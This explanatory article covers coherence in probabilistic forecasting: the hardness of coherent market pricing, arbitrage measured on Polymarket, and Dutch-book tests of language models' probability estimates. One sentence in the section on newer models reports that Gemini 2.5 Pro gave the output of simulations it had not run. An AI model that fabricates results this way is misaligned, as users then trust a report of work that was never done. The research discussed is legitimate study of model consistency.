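No program can assign coherent probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic, but a real forecaster has to answer only finitely many questions. Keeping even those answers coherent can take exponential time. Both prediction markets and language models give inconsistent probabilities that a trader could profit from.

### Why a finite list is still hard

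Suppose a market sells shares in a long list of claims about yes-or-no events, such as "A or B or not-C", and prices every claim at $1. The prices are coherent only if some combination of outcomes makes all the claims true at once. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the *satisfiability problem*. It belongs to *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems where a program can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time if it gets the right hint. Here the hint is the combination itself. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without a hint. A polynomial-time method for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

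Setting prices is harder than checking them. Hanson's logarithmic market maker has to add up one term for every possible outcome, and a race with 20 runners has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ finishing orders. Suppose a race has just three runners, and traders have bought so many shares in "A finishes ahead of B" that the price is almost $1. The orders with A ahead of B are ABC, ACB and CAB. A is ahead of C in two of them, so "A finishes ahead of C" should now cost about 67 cents, up from 50. With more runners and more bets, finding such a price amounts to counting the orders that fit a list of constraints, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues proved in 2008 that computing exact prices is this hard even for very restricted kinds of bet, including bets on which of two runners finishes ahead.

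Most market operators avoid the calculation by running a separate market for each question. The price of "A finishes ahead of C" then stays at 50 cents until somebody trades it, and the prices of linked questions can contradict each other. A trade that guarantees a profit from such a contradiction is called *arbitrage*, and it is a Dutch book against the market.

Miroslav Dudík, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock proposed a compromise in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation* (2012). Their program runs separate markets, which take little computation, and repeatedly checks their prices for contradictions of a kind it can find quickly. When it finds one, it makes the arbitrage trade itself, which removes the contradiction and saves the operator the profit that a trader would have taken. Some arbitrage remains because the program doesn't check for every kind of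 contradiction.

*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Christian Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) tries to remove all arbitrage. Coherent prices are always a weighted average of what the shares would pay in different possible outcomes. The method builds such an average one outcome at a time, using an integer-programming solver (software for optimisation problems with whole-number unknowns) to find each outcome. The solver may need exponential time in the worst case, but it is often much faster on real problems. Kroer and colleagues tested the method on bets from the 2010 American college basketball tournament, whose 63 games have about 9 × 10¹⁸ combinations of results.

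### Must markets be inefficient?

Philip Maymin made a much broader claim in *Markets Are Efficient If and Only If P = NP* (2011). He called a market efficient if its prices already reflect all the information in past prices. If a trader can either buy or stay out on each of n past days, there are 2ⁿ possible strategies. Checking whether a given strategy would have made money is quick, but checking them all is not, and Maymin argued that traders could reliably find the profitable ones only if P = NP. He also encoded satisfiability problems as groups of orders in which filling one order cancels the rest. He argued that an efficient market would find a way to fill one order from every group, which would solve the problem.

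The argument assumes that an efficient market must eliminate every profitable pattern, however hard it is to find. It also relies on worst cases, but the patterns in actual prices may be much easier to find. Many of the 2ⁿ strategies will have made money by luck, so failing to find them all is not evidence that prices fail to reflect useful information.

One could instead call a market efficient if no trader with realistic computing power can beat it. Logical induction takes this approach. No polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits from its prices, whether or not P = NP, although the program that sets the prices needs far more time than the traders do.

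### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Polymarket is a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. People use it to buy YES and NO shares in claims about future events. Each market on the site may have several claims, exactly one of which should turn out true. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. These contained 17,218 claims and included the markets on the 2024 American presidential election.

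They looked for two kinds of arbitrage. *Rebalancing* uses the prices within one market. If a YES share and a NO share in the same claim cost 95 cents together, a trader can buy both and collect $1. In a market with three possible outcomes, exactly two of the three NO shares will pay $1 each, so buying all three is profitable if they cost less than $2 in total.

*Combinatorial* arbitrage uses two linked markets. Suppose traders can bet on which party will win a state in one market and on the margin of victory in another. A share in a Democratic win costs 45 cents in the first market, and one share in each possible Republican margin costs 50 cents in total in the second. A trader who buys all of these shares pays 95 cents and gets $1 whichever party wins.

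Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders made about $39.6 million in total:

| Trade | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Buying YES and NO in one claim for less than $1 | $5.9 million |
| Selling YES and NO in one claim for more than $1 | $4.7 million |
| Buying YES on every outcome in a market | $11.1 million |
| Buying NO on every outcome in a market | $17.3 million |
| Selling YES or NO on every outcome in a market | $0.6 million |
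| Trading across two linked markets | $0.1 million |

Ten accounts made about a fifth of the money, and the most successful one made $2 million from just over 4,000 transactions.

Some of this profit may have involved risk. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases by the same account within about an hour as a single trade. Someone who bought YES at 40 cents, and then bought NO at 30 cents after news made the claim more likely, would show a guaranteed profit of 30 cents, but she risked a loss until she bought NO. Their figures for missed opportunities are even less certain. They report at least one opportunity in 7,051 of the claims, where YES and NO typically cost only about 60 cents together. But they carried the last known price forward for up to two and a half hours and then set it to zero, so there may have been no shares for sale at some of those prices.

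The sum from linked markets is small partly because the links are hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model examine 46,360 pairs of markets that ended on election day. It classified 1,576 pairs as linked, an automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers read those and accepted 13. They also required the linked shares to pay in exactly the same circumstances. This excludes pairs like "the team wins by two goals" and "the team wins", even though a trader can make a certain profit if the first costs more than the second. The $0.1 million is therefore not an estimate of the total incoherence across the site.

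Arbitrageurs correct prices only when the expected profit is large enough. Polymarket charged no fee on trades at the time, but price gaps smaller than the fee can last indefinitely on a site that charges one. Traders also face delays because they have to place each order separately. If the price of the second share rises before a trader buys it, she is left with a bet she could lose.

Her money may also be tied up for a long time. On Polymarket she can exchange a YES and a NO share in the same claim for $1 immediately, but shares in two linked markets generally pay only when the markets settle. If a pair costs 98 cents and pays $1 in a year, she earns about 2%, which may be less than she could get from a savings account. She also has to trust that both markets will settle consistently. When two players shared the 2024 world blitz chess title, Polymarket's rules allowed only one of them to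 count as the winner.

### Language models as bookmakers

Researchers can treat the probabilities in a language model's answers as prices, even though the model doesn't trade. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025), GPT-4o gave probabilities for 100 claims and their negations. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but the sum was off by more than 5 percentage points in 82 of the 100 pairs, and by more than 15 in 46.

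Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, worked out how much such contradictions are worth to a trader. They used a model's answers as the opening prices of logarithmic market makers, with Hanson's b set to $1. Suppose a model gives a claim 50% and its negation 60%. A trader can move the price of the claim to about 45 cents and the price of its negation to about 55. She gains 1 cent whether the claim is true or false, and no other trade guarantees her more. If the model gives the claim p and its negation q, her guaranteed profit in dollars is

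−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For 89% and 1%, whose total is also 10 points off, the formula gives nearly 6 cents, because the logarithmic market maker pays more for correcting errors near 0 or 1.

Paleka and colleagues applied the same method to ten rules, including those for "and", "or" and conditional probabilities, and asked each question separately. They counted a violation when a trader could make at least 1 cent. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, violated the negation rule in 58% of cases on questions from forecasting websites.

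More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Its correlation with the trader's average profit was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. For one rule about conditional probabilities, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. But for negation, the correlation on the news questions was −0.36, so models that broke this rule more badly tended to be more accurate. The Brier score also correlated with a model's error rate on MMLU, a general exam (0.55 and 0.38), so much of the link between consistency and accuracy may be that more capable models are better at both.

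### Correcting contradictions

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a model's forecasts by removing contradictions. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini a question and some related ones, then replaced its answer with the price the arbitrageur would have set. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules it corrected, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

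This seems to conflict with a theorem that Joel Predd and colleagues published in 2009, which implies that any incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by a coherent one with a better total Brier score, whatever happens. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total, so the forecast for the one question that the user asked can get worse. Suppose the forecasts are 50% for a claim and 60% for its negation. Moving them to 45% and 55% reduces the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005 whether the claim is true or false. If the claim is true, though, the forecast for the claim has got worse, since 45% is further from 100% than 50% is.

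Training a language model to forecast accurately may make its forecasts more coherent. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its violations on the tests by Paleka and colleagues.

### Results for newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model saw a stock's returns for the past 60 days and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The models answered 14 linked questions about each stock, each in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then used linear programming to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee by combining bets on any of the 14 answers.

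In one example, a model assigned 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". The first two add up to 3.3 percentage points less than the third, so a trader who bets on all three can guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per share traded.

The average guaranteed profit per share traded ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

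For GPT-OSS-120B, the profit depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. It fell almost to zero when they put all 14 questions in one message. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased the profit, and the most harmful ones increased it about tenfold. Randomness wasn't the main cause, because 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions. Questions that combined two stocks or several days also produced larger profits.

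In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about politics, technology and other news. When they asked linked questions in separate chats, a trader could usually exploit more than half of the groups of answers. When they asked the questions in one chat, the trader could exploit three of 30 groups for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models can apply the laws of probability to earlier answers in the same chat, but they have no fixed set of probabilities to use in a new one.

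Filbry and colleagues also tested coherence over time. They gave models starting probabilities for eight fictional classes of protein and the exact chance of each laboratory result for each class, then asked for new probabilities as results came in. Bayes' theorem gives the correct answers. Models that answered without writing out their reasoning were very inaccurate after a few results. The newer models gave nearly exact answers when they wrote out their reasoning.

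In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported the output of simulations it hadn't run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

### Traders who can combine only a few claims

Checking a few linked answers at a time takes little computation, while checking a whole set for coherence is NP-complete. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this difference to grade how well a model understands a vocabulary. A trader of level k can bet on at most k claims at once, and a rule of logic must connect them. At level 2, the trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two wordings of the same claim. At level 3, it can bet on "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C". By Dragonevskiy's definition, a model understands a vocabulary to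 degree (k, ε) if no trader of level k can guarantee a profit above ε per share traded.

Dragonevskiy cites logical induction as a forerunner, but he limits how many claims his traders can combine, whereas the 2016 paper limits how long traders can compute. His traders also need only a single sure profit, while those in the 2016 paper need an unlimited one.

Training on text might produce contradictory probabilities. Suppose half the texts in a collection are by a believer who always asserts φ, and half are by a sceptic who always denies it. The believer writes formally 80% of the time and the sceptic 20%. A program that predicts these texts perfectly gives φ a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. A trader can sell a share in φ for 80 cents after the formal question, buy one for 20 cents after the informal one, and keep 60 cents whether or not φ is true.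 More text of the same kind wouldn't remove the contradiction, because the program already predicts perfectly.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the program has made no mistake, since the style is evidence about who is writing, but points out that a user's choice of style is no evidence about φ. The example therefore shows that predicting text and answering questions consistently are different goals. It doesn't show how much of the incoherence in actual models comes from this difference.

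Before his first experiment, he had decided to abandon the project if the median profit was below 5 cents for all four of his small models, and it was at most 2.4 cents for each. He accepted this result for the measure he had chosen, but then analyzed the data in other ways and found larger profits from asking the same question in two formats. For a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the median profit was almost zero on questions about capital cities but 43 cents on questions about the heights of mountains.

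He then trained a smaller version of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, to answer factual questions while penalising it for the profit that a level-2 trader could make. Contradictions almost disappeared, but in half the runs the model's answers stopped tracking the truth. In some of these runs it gave every claim 50%, and in others it gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but not with the facts. Dragonevskiy prevented most of these failures by adding an *anchor*, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on claims whose truth he knew.

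| Guaranteed profit per share traded | Factual training only | With the anchor | With the anchor and the trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation (median) | 28 cents | 12 cents | 0.15 cents |
| One claim in two formats (mean) | 12 cents | 14 cents | 4 cents |

Accuracy on new factual questions was 85% with both penalties and 83% with neither. The model also became more consistent on level-3 claims like the ones about height, although the training had covered only level 2. The method was less stable at 7 billion parameters, where accuracy fell to 51% in one of four runs.

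These results need independent confirmation. The preprint is not peer-reviewed, and only Dragonevskiy's own files show that he set his criteria before each experiment. The models are small, and the test questions use the same few sentence patterns as the training questions. He read each probability from the first word of the answer, a method that failed unnoticed three times during the project.

### Consistently wrong

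Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model was almost certain of most of its answers, including those about fictional objects, which it had no way of knowing. Its low incoherence score is therefore at least partly due to overconfidence, since a model that always answers 0% or 100% breaks few of these rules as long as its answers don't contradict each other.

Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Her forecasts are perfectly coherent, and no trader can guarantee a profit from them before the market opens.

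A forecaster can also pass some coherence tests without knowing anything. If she answers 50% to every question, she passes the tests for negation and paraphrase. She fails on questions with more than two possible answers, because three candidates can't each have a 50% chance of winning the same election.
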